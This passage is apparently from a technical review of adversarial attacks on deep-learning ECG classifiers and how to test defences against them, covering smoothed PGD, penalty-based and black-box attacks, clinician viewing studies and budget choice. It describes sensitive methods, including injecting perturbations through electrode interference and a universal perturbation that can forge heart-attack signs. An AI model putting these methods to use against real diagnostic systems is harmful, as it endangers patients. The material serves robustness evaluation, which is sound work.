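SAP can produce only some of the smooth perturbations up to ε, because the budget limits θ before the blurring shrinks it. At 300 samples a second, for example, PGD's budget allows a smooth 20 Hz wave of height ε, but the tallest one SAP can make is about half that high.

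PGD runs are not fully optimised in practice, so SAP can still cause more errors in an experiment. On CPSC2018, Wiedeman and Wang's standard ensemble classified 33% of recordings correctly under PGD and 29% under SAP at their smallest perturbation budget. If both attacks worked under the same limits, PGD must have failed to find some perturbations within those limits that would have caused more errors.

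### Where the guarantee can fail

The most likely difference in limits is a second clipping step. Wiedeman and Wang describe a PGD that keeps the altered signal within ε of the original and also within any bounds on the signal's range. Their printed SAP update clips θ instead. On data scaled to run from −1 to 1, an R peak may already sit at 1. PGD with range clipping then cannot raise the peak, but SAP can raise it to as much as 1 + ε, which is outside the set that PGD searches. Giving both attacks the same range limits, or none, fixes this. Clipping SAP's final signal to the range is safe because it only moves samples back toward their original values. *ECGadv* omits range limits on the ground that voltage measurements, unlike pixels, have no fixed bounds.

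Padding can cause the same problem. Suppose a mask stops PGD from changing the zeros at the end of a short recording, but the tester applies SAP's mask to θ before the blurring. The blurring then spreads SAP's perturbation up to nine samples into the padding. To prevent this, the tester has to apply the mask after the blurring.

The proof also relies on the weights being nonnegative and adding up to one. If a tester adds up the five blurred copies without dividing by five, the perturbation can reach 5ε. A filter with negative weights can also exceed the limit, even if its weights add up to one. For example, the weights −0.25, 1.5 and −0.25 applied to θ values of −ε, ε and −ε give 2ε. Sharp low-pass filters usually have some negative weights, so anyone who replaces Han's kernels with such a filter should clip the perturbation again after filtering.

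The clipping rule that Shao and colleagues print for SAP, like their rule for PGD, measures the change from the previous step. If implemented as printed, it would let θ reach 60 after 60 steps of size 1, while PGD's budget is 10.

Han's PGD moves in whole-number steps, so it can never reach most of the fractional perturbations that blurring produces, even though the budget includes them. Smaller steps reduce this problem.

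With more than two classes, even a perfect PGD attack on cross-entropy might fail to change a correct label that SAP changes. One perturbation could give the right label a probability of 0.28 and each of three wrong labels 0.24, so the classifier is still right, with a loss of 1.27. Another could give the right label 0.30 and one wrong label 0.60, which makes the classifier wrong even though the loss is only 1.20. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would return the first. Maximising the largest wrong logit minus the right one avoids this problem, because that difference is positive exactly when the label is wrong.

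### What the kernels remove

Blurring has little effect on slow oscillations and nearly removes fast ones. If θ oscillates at a frequency f and the recorder takes f_s samples a second, the perturbation oscillates at the same frequency with its height multiplied by

$$H(f) = h_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{9} h_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi f k}{f_s}\right)$$

At 5 Hz and 300 samples a second, one cycle lasts 60 samples. The 19-sample kernel covers less than a third of it, so the values it averages are similar and H is 0.94. An oscillation of height 10 in θ becomes one of height 9.4 in the ECG. At 50 Hz, one cycle lasts six samples. The kernel covers about three cycles, so the highs and lows mostly cancel, H is 0.11, and the height drops from 10 to 1.1. The fastest possible oscillation, which alternates in sign from sample to sample, keeps 4% of its height.

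The kernels weaken a perturbation gradually as its frequency rises. They keep 79% of it at 10 Hz, 41% at 20 Hz and 17% at 40 Hz, the upper limit of the AliveCor recorder's filter. So a SAP perturbation still has some content above 40 Hz, which the recorder would normally have removed, though much less than a square wave has.

Nearly all of the remaining 11% at 50 Hz comes from the narrowest kernel, which has five samples and σ = 1. This kernel alone keeps 59% of a 50 Hz oscillation, so it contributes about 12% when the five kernels are averaged. The other four slightly reduce the total. Dropping the narrowest kernel would smooth the attack more than lengthening the longest one.

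### One recipe at three sampling rates

Kernel sizes are given in samples, so a kernel's duration depends on the recorder's sampling rate. A 19-sample kernel spans 63 milliseconds at 300 Hz, 152 milliseconds at 125 Hz and 38 milliseconds at 500 Hz. The table shows the fraction of an oscillation's amplitude that remains after smoothing at the sampling rates of the three common datasets.

| Sampling rate and kernels | Longest kernel | 5 Hz | 10 Hz | 50 Hz |
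|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 Hz (PhysioNet 2017), Han's | 63 ms | 94% | 79% | 11% |
| 125 Hz (MIT-BIH beats), Han's | 152 ms | 71% | 31% | 2% |
| 500 Hz (CPSC2018), Han's | 38 ms | 98% | 92% | 22% |
| 500 Hz (CPSC2018), Wiedeman and Wang's | 42 ms | 96% | 86% | 1% |

On MIT-BIH beats, Han's longest kernel is wider than a normal QRS complex, which lasts less than about 100 milliseconds, so SAP with these settings can hardly reshape the QRS complex and mostly raises or lowers whole stretches of the beat. At 500 Hz, the same settings allow much finer changes. A classifier could therefore look more robust to SAP on MIT-BIH than on CPSC2018 only because the attack was more restricted there.

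Wiedeman and Wang changed the kernels for CPSC2018 to sizes of 9, 11, 15, 19 and 21 samples, with σ of 5, 7, 10, 13 and 17 samples. Their largest σ is 34 milliseconds, almost the same as Han's 33, but its kernel is only 21 samples long. Matching the duration of Han's kernel would take 31 or 33 samples. Their smallest σ is 10 milliseconds, three times Han's, so the new set lacks a narrow kernel like Han's that lets fast changes through. Together, the new kernels smooth slightly less than Han's at 10 Hz and far more at 50 Hz. The two SAP tests in their paper, on PhysioNet 2017 and on CPSC2018, therefore differ in smoothness as well as in data and budget.

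A tester can keep the smoothing constant by multiplying the kernel sizes and σ values by the new sampling rate divided by 300, then rounding each size to an odd number. At 125 Hz, the 19-sample kernel becomes 7 or 9 samples with σ of about 4.2. The narrowest kernel shrinks to about two samples and barely blurs, so the conversion is only approximate for that kernel.

When an ECG has several leads, the attack blurs θ along each lead separately, which preserves any linear relation between leads. For example, if θ for lead III equals θ for lead II minus θ for lead I, the blurred signals satisfy the same equation, and so does the altered ECG.

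### A penalty on roughness

*ECGadv* uses no kernel. It makes roughness costly and lets the attack decide how much of it to accept. The cost is the variance of the differences between neighbouring samples of the perturbation:

$$d_{smooth}(\delta) = \text{var}(\delta_i - \delta_{i-1}), \qquad i = 2, \dots, n$$

The attack then minimises this cost plus a term for the label, as in the Carlini-Wagner attack:

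$$d_{smooth}(\delta) + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \ne t} z_i - z_t,\; 0\right)$$

The second term is zero once the target label t has at least as high a logit as every other class.

A perturbation that alternates between +1 and −1 has differences of ±2 between consecutive samples and a penalty of 4. A 5 Hz sine wave of the same height, sampled 300 times a second, has a penalty of about 0.0055. For the same penalty, the slow wave can be about 27 times as tall. Unlike SAP's kernels, the penalty allows a sharp jump at any point, and the attack will make one if it changes the label for a small enough increase in the penalty.

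The paper also considers dynamic time warping, which stretches two curves in time before comparing their shapes. It agrees better with human judgements of similarity than sample-by-sample distance does. A version with usable gradients took 12.28 seconds per iteration, compared with 0.05 seconds for the smoothness cost, and each example needs hundreds of iterations.

*ECGadv* says that a penalty of zero means the perturbation is constant, so the altered ECG keeps its exact shape. But a perturbation that rises by the same amount at every sample also has zero variance in its differences, so the penalty doesn't discourage a steady slope, however steep. However, the attack keeps the altered recording at a mean of zero and a variance of one, which rules out a constant shift and limits how steep a slope can be.

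The attacks targeted a 34-layer network for PhysioNet 2017. The test used the first 360 correctly classified recordings each of normal rhythm, AF and other rhythm, and the first 220 of noise. Three attacks on each recording, one toward each wrong label, made 3,900 attacks per cost function. The cost functions included the sum of squared changes, and d_smooth plus 0.01 times that sum.

| Original label and target | Squared changes | Smoothness | Combination |
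|---|---|---|---|
| Other rhythm to normal | 95.0% | 100% | 100% |
| AF to normal | 97.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Other rhythm to AF | 99.4% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Noise to normal | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| The other eight pairs | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The attack failed 31 times with squared changes, once with the smoothness penalty and never with the two combined. These results are not comparable to Han's 74%, because Han's attack could change each sample by at most 10 units, while this one has no limit and can keep enlarging the perturbation until the label changes. Such an attack should succeed nearly 100% of the time on almost any undefended network.

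*ECGadv* also describes a second attack, in which someone uses electromagnetic interference to inject a signal into the patient's electrodes. This attacker does not know when the recording starts, and the device will filter the signal. The method therefore optimises the perturbation over many random time shifts, and removes everything below 0.05 Hz and at 50 and 60 Hz during the optimisation. Each perturbation was made from a single recording and tested by adding it to 100 others of the same class with 200 random shifts. Average success rates for the 12 pairs of labels ranged from 97.45% to 100%. The tests ran entirely in software because the team had no patient simulator. The two filters in the tests removed only slow drift and mains hum, so the result does not show that the perturbations would get through a recorder that cuts off everything above 40 Hz.

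### A smoothed attack without gradients

The boundary attack needs only the classifier's final label. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge's *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced it for images. The attack starts from an input that the classifier already gets wrong and moves toward the original in small random steps, keeping only those that leave the label wrong. The attacker can stop at any time and have a working adversarial example, and more steps make the perturbation smaller.

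Lam, Quan and colleagues (2020), in *Hard-Label Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Deep Electrocardiogram Classifier*, adapted the attack to ECGs. To make an AF recording pass as normal, they start with a real recording of normal rhythm. Each round then has four stages:

1. Draw random noise and remove the part that points toward or away from the AF recording.
2. Move the current signal along this noise while keeping its distance from the AF recording constant.
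3. Move a small fraction of the way toward the AF recording.
4. Ask the classifier for a label. Keep the new signal if the label is still "normal", and otherwise return to the previous one.

If most steps succeed, the attack makes them larger, and if most fail, it makes them smaller. Without smoothing, the random noise produced visibly jagged ECGs. Lam's team therefore pass the noise through a Hanning filter, a weighted average whose weights rise and fall like one hump of a cosine. In the first stage they replace the noise η with

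$$\eta \circledast h - \langle \eta \circledast h, e\rangle\, e$$

where h is the filter and e is the direction toward the original recording, scaled to a length of one. A window of five samples did too little. They took the ten worst results out of 120 and lengthened the window until the smoothness cost from *ECGadv* stopped falling, at 41 samples. At 300 Hz this is 137 milliseconds, and the filter leaves almost nothing above about 15 Hz. Han's kernels still pass 41% of a 20 Hz oscillation.

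The filter smooths only the noise, though. The first perturbation is the difference between two unrelated heart recordings, including tall R peaks in different places. Each step toward the original shrinks these sharp features without smoothing them, so the perturbation becomes smooth only if the attack runs long enough for them to fade. SAP's kernels, by contrast, guarantee the limit on jumps from the first step.

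Lam and colleagues needed an average of 31,564 queries per recording. An attacker can easily make that many with a copy of the classifier or an online service that accepts uploads. On a device that labels only live 30-second recordings, they would take about 11 days. Filtering the noise may also reduce the number of queries needed. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) had already restricted the boundary attack on images to gradual changes across the image, because every rejected step requires another query.

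On the same network, the black-box perturbations were 62% smaller than *ECGadv*'s in L2 norm and 16% better on the smoothness cost. An attacker with access to the gradients could run the same random search, so the gap more likely reflects what each attack minimises than any advantage of black-box access. The boundary attack keeps reducing the distance to the original for thousands of rounds, while a white-box attack that minimises only the smoothness cost does not penalise a large perturbation if it changes slowly.

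## Whether the altered ECG still looks real, and how large a change to allow

SAP's kernels and *ECGadv*'s penalty make perturbations smooth so that a doctor would accept the altered ECG as genuine and give the same diagnosis as before. Smoothness doesn't guarantee this, so both teams showed their altered recordings to people.

### The recordings that Han's attack turned

Han and colleagues attacked a 13-layer convolutional network, which they describe as a winner of the 2017 PhysioNet challenge. They trained it on 90% of the recordings and tested it on the remaining 850 or so. SAP with a budget of 10 changed the label on 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. If the network's average accuracy of 0.88 holds for the whole test set, its robust accuracy was about 23% (26% of 88%). The 74% figure covers all four classes, although Medical Xpress described it as normal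 ECGs that the network mistook for AF.

A recording can have many adversarial versions, so an attacker doesn't have to produce one exact signal. Han's team added random noise to their adversarial examples and smoothed the results, which gave new adversarial examples for 87.6% of the recordings they had already made the network misclassify. They also took pairs of adversarial versions of the same recording and joined the left part of one to the right part of the other at a point where the two signals crossed. The network misclassified these hybrids too.

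An attack can also succeed by changing the ECG so much that the new label is correct. To rule this out, Han's team asked a medicine specialist and a cardiac electrophysiologist (heart-rhythm specialist) whether 250 altered ECGs belonged to the same class as their originals. On average they said yes for 246.5 pairs, so only seven of their 500 judgments (1.4%) were no. The preprint also says the network misdiagnosed 98.6% of the signals the attack created. That figure can only refer to signals that had already changed the network's label, so it is not the attack's success rate, which is 74%.

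The readers saw each altered ECG next to its original and saw no other pairs, so "same class" was an easy answer to give. A few pairs from different classes would have shown how readily they answered "different".

### What two readers can establish

In a separate test, the same team asked clinicians to pick out the altered ECG in 100 pairs made with PGD and 100 pairs made with SAP. The clinicians were right on average for 95% of the PGD pairs and 62% of the SAP pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If they recognised the altered ECG in some pairs and guessed in the rest, they recognised it in 90% of the PGD pairs and 24% of the SAP pairs.

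The difference between the two attacks is much too large to be due to chance. But SAP's perturbations were still sometimes visible to these readers. The electrophysiologist got 65% of the SAP pairs right, a score that guessing would match or beat less than 0.2% of the time. The other reader got 59%, which guessing would match or beat about 4% of the time. Han and colleagues nevertheless call the examples "invisible to human expert evaluation" in the abstract of the 2020 journal version. Medical Xpress repeats the 74% and the 1.4% in its account of the journal version, while the 95% and 62% come from the preprint.

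Two readers are enough to show that some specialists find SAP much harder to spot than PGD, but too few to show how much specialists differ. A third reader might have scored 55% or 80%. The scores also depend on how the traces were displayed. Standard ECG paper shows 1 millivolt as 10 millimetres, so a change of 10 microvolts would be a tenth of a millimetre high. Readers who caught 95% of the PGD examples were probably looking at enlarged traces, or else one unit in these files is larger than 1 microvolt.

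### The viewing study in ECGadv

*ECGadv* compares two lists of numbers between −1 and 1 that differ by 0.1 in a few places. The lists look nearly the same when drawn as grey pixels but are easy to tell apart when drawn as curves. A size limit borrowed from image research can therefore allow changes that are obvious on an ECG.

To find out which cost function produces the least noticeable changes, the team recruited 57 people without medical training through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants viewed sets of three ECGs, an original and two adversarial versions, and chose the version closer to the original. Each of the three comparisons used 600 sets, and five people judged each set, for a total of 9,000 judgments. The table shows how often each cost function won a majority of the five votes.

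| Comparison | First won | First won with 4 or 5 votes | Second won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness against squared changes | 81.34% | 58.67% | 18.66% |
| Combination against squared changes | 84% | 65.5% | 16% |
| Smoothness against combination | 59.67% | 31.83% | 40.33% |

Viewers usually found ECGs with smooth perturbations closer to the original, even though an attack that minimises squared changes should normally produce a smaller perturbation when measured by squared change. The amount of change is therefore a poor guide to how visible it is. The study only ranks the cost functions, though. Viewers had to choose between two altered ECGs, so the one they chose may still look different from the original.

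In a different task, three cardiologists classified 48 ECGs, made up of 12 originals and three altered versions of each. They saw the ECGs one at a time in random order and did not know which were altered, so this is a better test of whether the alterations change the diagnosis than Han's side-by-side pairs. All three gave every altered version the same label as its original (108 of 108). With only 12 originals, though, a larger set could still contain a fair number of exceptions.

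The cardiologists were just as consistent on the versions made with squared changes, even though these contained runs of small peaks that *ECGadv* calls almost impossible in a heart rhythm. They noticed small disturbances but thought the instrument might have caused them. Most of the changes were in the low parts of the trace, and the cardiologists were judging the intervals between peaks.

### Should a test count changes that a doctor would notice?

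*SCAR*, a preprint from December 2025, makes the most direct case for counting only plausible changes. It calls the cardiologist a "Human Firewall" who recognises jagged noise as an artefact and discards it. On this view, a classifier that fails only on jagged signals is at little risk in a hospital, and a test based on them exaggerates that risk. A related argument applies even without an attacker. A recorder that filters out everything above 40 Hz can't produce PGD's square waves, so a classifier's errors on them are a poor guide to how often it will fail in ordinary use.

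The firewall argument assumes that a cardiologist looks at the trace. Han and colleagues wrote in 2019 that tens of millions of Americans would soon be wearing single-lead devices, and that having clinicians analyse so many ECGs was impractical. *ECGadv* describes similar targets, such as an insurer's checking software or a cloud diagnosis service. In these settings, nobody is there to see a square wave. Software could look for one, but it would then be part of the system, and the tester should attack it together with the classifier.

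Even when a cardiologist reads the trace, a smooth perturbation helps the attacker less than the firewall argument suggests. The readers in both studies almost always reached the same diagnosis on altered and original ECGs, so a doctor who makes an independent diagnosis will overrule the classifier whether or not the perturbation is visible. Smoothness helps most when someone only checks that the trace looks like a proper recording and then trusts the computer's label. That may well be a common arrangement, but it is only one of the ways a clinician can be involved.

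Implausible perturbations are also worth keeping because they show what a classifier depends on. Han and colleagues note that people classify ECGs by coarse features, such as the RR interval and the shape of the P wave, which small changes barely affect. If a jagged change preserves those features but still changes the predicted label, the classifier must be using something else. *CPR* attributes the weakness of ECG models to their reliance on patterns that accompany a disease in the training data but aren't part of it. Those patterns might be missing or different in recordings from another hospital, so the classifier could fail there without any attack.

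For a device that classifies ECGs without human review, there is little reason to leave jagged perturbations out of the tests. For a hospital system where doctors check the traces, results under SAP are more relevant, but a tester still loses nothing by reporting PGD as well. Leaving PGD out is riskier, because SAP's perturbations lie inside PGD's budget and a test with SAP alone cannot find errors that need sharper changes.

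SAP's kernels also cover only one part of plausibility. They rule out sudden jumps, but they allow a smooth bump halfway between two heartbeats, where a healthy heart produces none. Yang, Peracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, try to restrict the whole shape. They use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an ECG into a short code and then rebuilds the ECG from it. PGD changes the code, and the decoder turns the result back into a signal:

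$$x_{adv} = \text{Dec}(\text{Enc}(x) + \delta)$$

The decoder has learned from real ECGs from children, so it should tend to produce realistic ones. The budget is harder to interpret, because Yang's limit of 0.5 applies to the code and doesn't correspond to a fixed number of microvolts. The rebuilt ECG also differs from the original even when δ is zero, so a tester has to separate errors caused by rebuilding from those caused by the attack.

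The printed objective also has a problem. It is meant to keep the altered ECG close to the original, but it subtracts their cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two signals match in shape) from a quantity that the attack maximises, so as written it favours making the two less alike. Subtracting a distance would have the intended effect.

### One perturbation for every patient

Han's attack computes a new perturbation for each recording. A universal perturbation is a single signal v that the attacker adds to every recording, so the attacker needs no access to a patient's ECG beforehand. *SCAR* looks for one by maximising the average loss over a whole dataset. Each step computes the gradient for v, removes frequencies above 15 Hz, smooths the result over 25 samples (50 milliseconds), and uses this smoothed gradient g′ in the update

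$$v_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(v_t + \alpha\,\frac{g'_t}{\|g'_t\|_2}\right)$$

where Π clips each lead to its own limit. The limits are 0.1 millivolts for the limb leads and the chest lead V1, and 0.2 millivolts for the other chest leads, V2 to V6.

According to *SCAR*, the usual limit of 10 microvolts is too tight for a universal perturbation because heartbeats differ so much between patients. This is plausible, since a change that fools the classifier on one person's ECG may not work on another's. But the reported experiments don't test it directly. They vary the limit for V2 to V6 from 20 to 600 microvolts and keep it at 100 microvolts for the limb leads and V1, so even the mildest attack could change several leads by ten times the usual limit. The claim also doesn't apply to attacks on single recordings. If one unit in Han's data is 1 microvolt, as *SCAR* assumes when it cites that work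 for the limit, 10 microvolts was enough to change the classification of 74% of them.

In *ECGadv*, perturbations designed for unseen recordings succeeded more than 97% of the time. The method sets a minimum perturbation size as well as a maximum, because a larger perturbation is more likely to work on other people's ECGs. Shortening the perturbed stretch from 30 seconds to 5 usually reduced the success rate sharply, although attacks toward the broad class "other rhythm" often still worked.

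At its chosen limits, *SCAR* changed 82.46% of labels on the network used to compute the perturbation. When it tested a range of limits, however, the rate at the same 0.2 millivolts was above 90%, and the paper does not explain the difference. A standard universal attack with the same limits, smoothed only after optimisation, changed 80.27%, so smoothing during optimisation made little difference on this network. It mattered more on a second network, where *SCAR* changed 58.09% of labels and the standard attack 16.60%. On a third, which combines convolutional layers with a transformer, the standard attack did slightly better, with 34.78% compared with 30.95%.

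Of the ECGs whose classification *SCAR* changed, 90.2% were labeled myocardial infarction (heart attack). The preprint attributes this to the perturbation forging ST elevation, a raised stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave that is a classic sign of a heart attack. Its figures show one example. But the formula adds v at the same sample positions in every recording without aligning the heartbeats, so a bump that raises the ST segment in one patient could land on the P wave of another. The classifier's labels alone therefore don't prove that most of the altered traces look like heart attacks to a cardiologist. *SCAR* says that cardiologists found changes below 0.2 millivolts plausible, but doesn't report how many cardiologists took part or any scores.

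### When the change alters the diagnosis

If the forgery works as described, the classifier may be reading the altered ECG correctly, in which case a doctor would make the same diagnosis from it. This is still a serious attack on a patient, but it is poor evidence that the classifier is fragile. Wiedeman and Wang define adversarial attacks as changes that leave the meaning of the input intact, and robust accuracy is meaningful only for such changes.

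*SCAR*'s limits are close to the size of change that would alter a doctor's reading of the ECG. Doctors usually count an ST segment as raised when it is at least 0.1 millivolts too high in two neighbouring leads, or 0.2 millivolts in V2 and V3 for men aged 40 and over. *SCAR* allows changes of the same size in those leads, so its perturbation alone could raise a flat ST segment to the threshold. If a patient's ST segments are already 0.09 millivolts high, a change of 0.01 millivolts would be enough. No budget is completely safe for recordings this close to a threshold, and a tester may want to leave them out or report them separately.

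A rhythm diagnosis depends on features such as P waves and RR intervals. P waves are often only 0.1 to 0.2 millivolts tall, so a smooth change of 0.1 millivolts can flatten a small one. The same change is too small to move the much taller R peaks, so the RR intervals stay regular. The altered ECG doesn't look like AF, but a doctor might no longer call it normal. Wiedeman and Wang's largest budget on PhysioNet would be 0.1 millivolts if one unit is 1 microvolt. PGD can cause another problem at that size, because the PhysioNet classes include "noise". A normal ECG covered in 0.1-millivolt square waves may belong in that class, in which case the "noise" label would be correct.

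Sometimes a doctor can't tell from an altered ECG whether its original label still fits. Yang and colleagues train their classifier to detect weak pumping of the heart's left ventricle, using labels from ultrasound scans. The attack doesn't change the patient's heart, but no reader can confirm from the altered trace that it still shows the same pumping strength. For a classifier like this, the tester has to justify the size of the allowed change in some other way, for example by comparing it with the noise in ordinary recordings. That comparison has limits too, since Venton and colleagues point out that noise causes errors by clinicians as well as by machines.

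### Choosing the range of budgets

Two classifiers can rank differently at different budgets, so a test at only one budget may lead the tester to choose the wrong one. For example, classifier A might have a robust accuracy of 70% at 10 microvolts and 10% at 40, while classifier B has 60% and 40%. Someone who tested only at 10 microvolts would choose A, even if the budget that mattered was 40. Testing at five budgets that double each time, such as 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 microvolts, would show roughly where the ranking changes. The tester should choose the budgets before seeing any results, to avoid picking a range that makes a defence look better than it is.

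The lower end should be no smaller than the recorder can store. If a device saves whole microvolts, rounding would erase a perturbation of 0.3. The upper end should be below the size at which the correct diagnosis starts to change. Where doctors can make the diagnosis from the trace, a blind reading can locate that point:

1. Make altered recordings at each budget with both attacks, including some that failed to change the classifier's label.
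2. Mix them with the originals, and include some originals twice.
3. Show them one at a time at normal size, and ask several cardiologists for a diagnosis.
4. Compare how often a reader's diagnosis changes between an original and its altered version with how often it changes between two viewings of the same original.

Readers sometimes diagnose the same ECG differently on a second viewing, and repeating the originals measures how often this happens. If altered ECGs change the diagnosis no more often than that, the budget is probably acceptable for these attacks. Being sure takes a fair number of recordings, because a reader who changes no diagnoses in 100 independent cases could still have a true rate of changed diagnoses of about 3%.

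Even a large reading study covers only the perturbations that the attacks happened to find. PGD and SAP look for changes that mislead the classifier, and another change of the same size might mislead a doctor. Where a diagnostic threshold is known, a tester can calculate whether any perturbation within the budget could push a recording across it. For example, doctors measure the height of an ST segment from the baseline just before the QRS complex. A perturbation with a budget of 20 microvolts can raise the segment by 20 and lower the baseline by 20, which adds 40 microvolts to the measured height. If the threshold is 100 microvolts (0.1 millivolts), no perturbation within that budget can bring a recording up to it when the ST segments are all less than 60 microvolts high.

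## Attacking the defended classifier itself or an undefended copy

The same attack at the same budget can give very different results depending on which network's gradients it uses. A direct attack computes the perturbation on the classifier being tested. A transferred attack computes it on another network, often an undefended one with the same architecture, and feeds the altered ECGs to the tested classifier. A transferred attack is a black-box attack on the tested classifier, even if PGD or SAP had full access to the other network's weights.

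### Why a perturbation can fail on another network

Suppose PGD makes a small perturbation on a source network whose gradient at sample t is s_t. It moves each sample by ε in the direction of that gradient's sign. If the classifier under test has gradients g_t, its loss rises by about

$$\Delta L_{transferred} = \epsilon \sum_t g_t \cdot \text{sign}(s_t), \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \Delta L_{direct} = \epsilon \sum_t |g_t|$$

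for a direct attack. Samples where the two gradients have the same sign raise the loss, and samples where the signs differ lower it. If all the g_t are equally large and the signs agree on a fraction p of the samples, the transferred attack has 2p − 1 times the effect of the direct one. With 60% agreement that is a fifth, so a transferred attack with a budget of 10 does as much as a direct attack with a budget of 2. With 50% agreement it does nothing.

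Transferred attacks work because networks trained on the same recordings usually share some sensitivities. But a defence can change the signs of a classifier's gradients without making them smaller. A transferred attack then loses most of its effect, while a direct attack does as much damage as before.

### Shao's experiment

Shao and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same defended classifiers. They used PhysioNet 2017 to train the 13-layer network that Han's team had attacked, with five training runs for each defence. SAP used 20 initial PGD steps followed by 40 smoothed steps, and PGD used 20 steps. The table gives the average accuracy over the five runs. Jacobian regularisation penalises large gradients with respect to the signal, and noise-to-signal regularisation penalises changes in the logits that are large relative to the logits.

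| Training method | SAP, transferred | SAP, direct | PGD, transferred | PGD, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 42.6% | – | 39.1% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 76.8% | 42.2% | 75.2% | 38.1% |
| Defensive distillation | 76.8% | 50.8% | 75.6% | 45.8% |
| Noise-to-signal regularisation | 83.6% | 73.4% | 83.2% | 71.0% |
| Adversarial training | 85.5% | 80.4% | 85.4% | 78.6% |
| Adversarial distillation training | 86.3% | 82.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

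The paper's reported declines imply a clean accuracy of about 86% or 87% for every method. Transferred SAP therefore barely affected adversarial training and the team's own method, adversarial distillation training, and it lowered the accuracy of even the weakest defence by only about ten points. Direct SAP lowered accuracy by another 34.5 points for Jacobian regularisation and another 26 for defensive distillation, but by five for adversarial training and 3.6 for adversarial distillation training.

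The ranking of the defences is the same in all four columns, so the transferred test would have been enough to pick the best one. But Jacobian regularisation is only seven points behind noise-to-signal regularisation in that test, compared with 31 points in the direct test, where it is level with no defence.

The paper also says that Jacobian regularisation did worse than no defence under direct SAP. The results don't support this claim, because the difference is 0.3 points and the standard deviation across the five training runs is about seven points for both. With this much variation, studies that train each network only once can mislead, since a single undefended network from this experiment could easily have scored 35% or 50%.

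More than half of the original recordings are normal, so accuracy understates the harm to the rarer classes. The study's F1 score weights all four classes equally. For adversarial distillation training, F1 falls from 0.77 under transferred SAP to 0.68 under direct SAP, while accuracy falls by only 3.6 points.

All of these scores may be too high. To balance the classes, the team doubled the AF recordings and copied the noise recordings five times, and the paper describes splitting the data into training and test sets after this step. If that was the order, about 90% of the AF recordings in the test set, and nearly all the noise recordings, have an identical copy in the training set. A network can classify these recordings correctly by memorising them. Every method had the same advantage, so the differences between columns are more trustworthy than the percentages themselves.

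### Defensive distillation and the team's own method

Defensive distillation trains two identical networks in succession. The first learns from the ordinary labels. The second starts from scratch and learns to reproduce the first network's probabilities, known as soft labels. An ambiguous recording might have a soft label of 60% AF and 35% other rhythm, which tells the second network that the two classes resemble each other. A temperature T controls how even the probabilities are:

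$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l(x)/T}}$$

With logits of 4, 1, 0 and 0, the top class has a softmax probability of 92% at temperature T = 1 and 45% at T = 4.

According to Shao and colleagues, a higher temperature T makes it harder for SAP to find a perturbation by shrinking the network's gradients. This argument is weak for SAP and PGD, because both use only the sign of each gradient. The study's default is also T = 1, where the temperature has no effect. If the tables use that default, the 50.8% reflects soft labels alone, and a higher temperature remains untested.

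Adversarial distillation training adds SAP examples to both stages. After a ten-step attack on each batch of recordings, the network trains on the original and altered signals with equal weight. In the second stage, an altered recording keeps the soft label of its original. The team also tried adding the examples to only one stage:

| SAP examples in | Accuracy under direct SAP |
|---|---|
| neither stage (defensive distillation) | 50.8% |
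| the first stage only | 76.6% |
| the second stage only | 81.5% |
| both stages | 82.7% |

The second row is surprising because learning from the soft labels of a network trained on altered signals raised the classifier's accuracy by 26 points, even though the classifier itself was never trained on such signals. However, ordinary adversarial training reaches 80.4% with a single network. The full method is 2.3 points more accurate, which is more than the variation between training runs, but it requires training two networks instead of one, each for 100 epochs.

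### A missing comparison

In the transferred tests, the altered ECGs came from undefended networks. For "no defence", the paper's transferred table repeats the direct result of 42.6%, because the network that produced the altered ECGs is also the one being tested. A fairer baseline would be a second undefended network, trained separately and tested on the altered ECGs from the first. The team already had five undefended networks and could have tested each one's altered ECGs on the other four.

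Without that baseline, nobody can tell how much of the 76.8%, if any, is due to Jacobian regularisation. Under direct attack these classifiers were no better than undefended ones, so they may have behaved like undefended networks from a separate training run. Defensive distillation, which also gave little protection under direct attack, had almost exactly the same transferred score. Perhaps any newly trained copy of this network would classify about 77% of the recordings correctly under transferred SAP, because the perturbations fit one particular set of weights.

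The Jacobian penalty may have done so little because of the scale of the signal. The team took the penalty's strength, 44, from Ma and Liang's study of 12-lead ECGs. If that study scaled its signals to run from −1 to 1, as Ma did for CPSC2018, a change of one unit there was as large as the tallest peak. A budget of 10 suggests that Shao's inputs were in stored units, where a peak can be around 1,000. Gradients per unit would then be about 1,000 times smaller, and a penalty on their squares about a million times weaker. The poor result under direct attack may therefore be due more to the chosen strength than to the method.

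### Source of the attack or type of attack

In this study, switching from a transferred to a direct attack lowered accuracy much more than switching from SAP to PGD. Averaged over the seven defences, including the two one-stage variants, accuracy was 13 points lower under direct SAP than under transferred SAP, and another 2.7 points lower under direct PGD. The two effects were closest for adversarial distillation training, at 3.6 and 1.6 points respectively.

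All seven defences scored higher against PGD attacks transferred from an undefended copy than against SAP attacks made directly on the defended classifier. For Jacobian regularisation, the scores were 75.2% and 42.2%. A paper that tests with PGD, the stronger attack, can therefore still report higher scores if it transfers the attack.

This comparison has two weaknesses. SAP had three times as much computation as PGD, and PGD might have done more damage with an equal amount. The paper also states the budget of 10 only for PGD, though its treatment of PGD as SAP without the smoothed steps suggests that both had the same budget.

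The experiments on the number of smoothed steps show the same pattern. Shao and colleagues saw accuracy rise more over the first ten steps under direct attack than under transferred attack. The transferred attacks did less harm to begin with, and smoothing reduced that harm by about the same proportion. With defensive distillation, for example, SAP caused 89% as much loss of accuracy as PGD in both settings.

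The team also ran PGD at budgets from 5 to 25, and accuracy again fell less under transferred attacks than under direct ones. Neither curve shows accuracy at a full budget of 25, since the steps add up to only 20.

### The boundary attack

The boundary attack, which needs only the classifier's final label, could have shown whether the defences were merely misleading the gradients. Shao and colleagues ran the ECG version by Lam's team on the five undefended networks, which produced between 250 and 300 adversarial examples per network. They then gave these examples to the defended classifiers:

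| Training method | Accuracy on the boundary examples |
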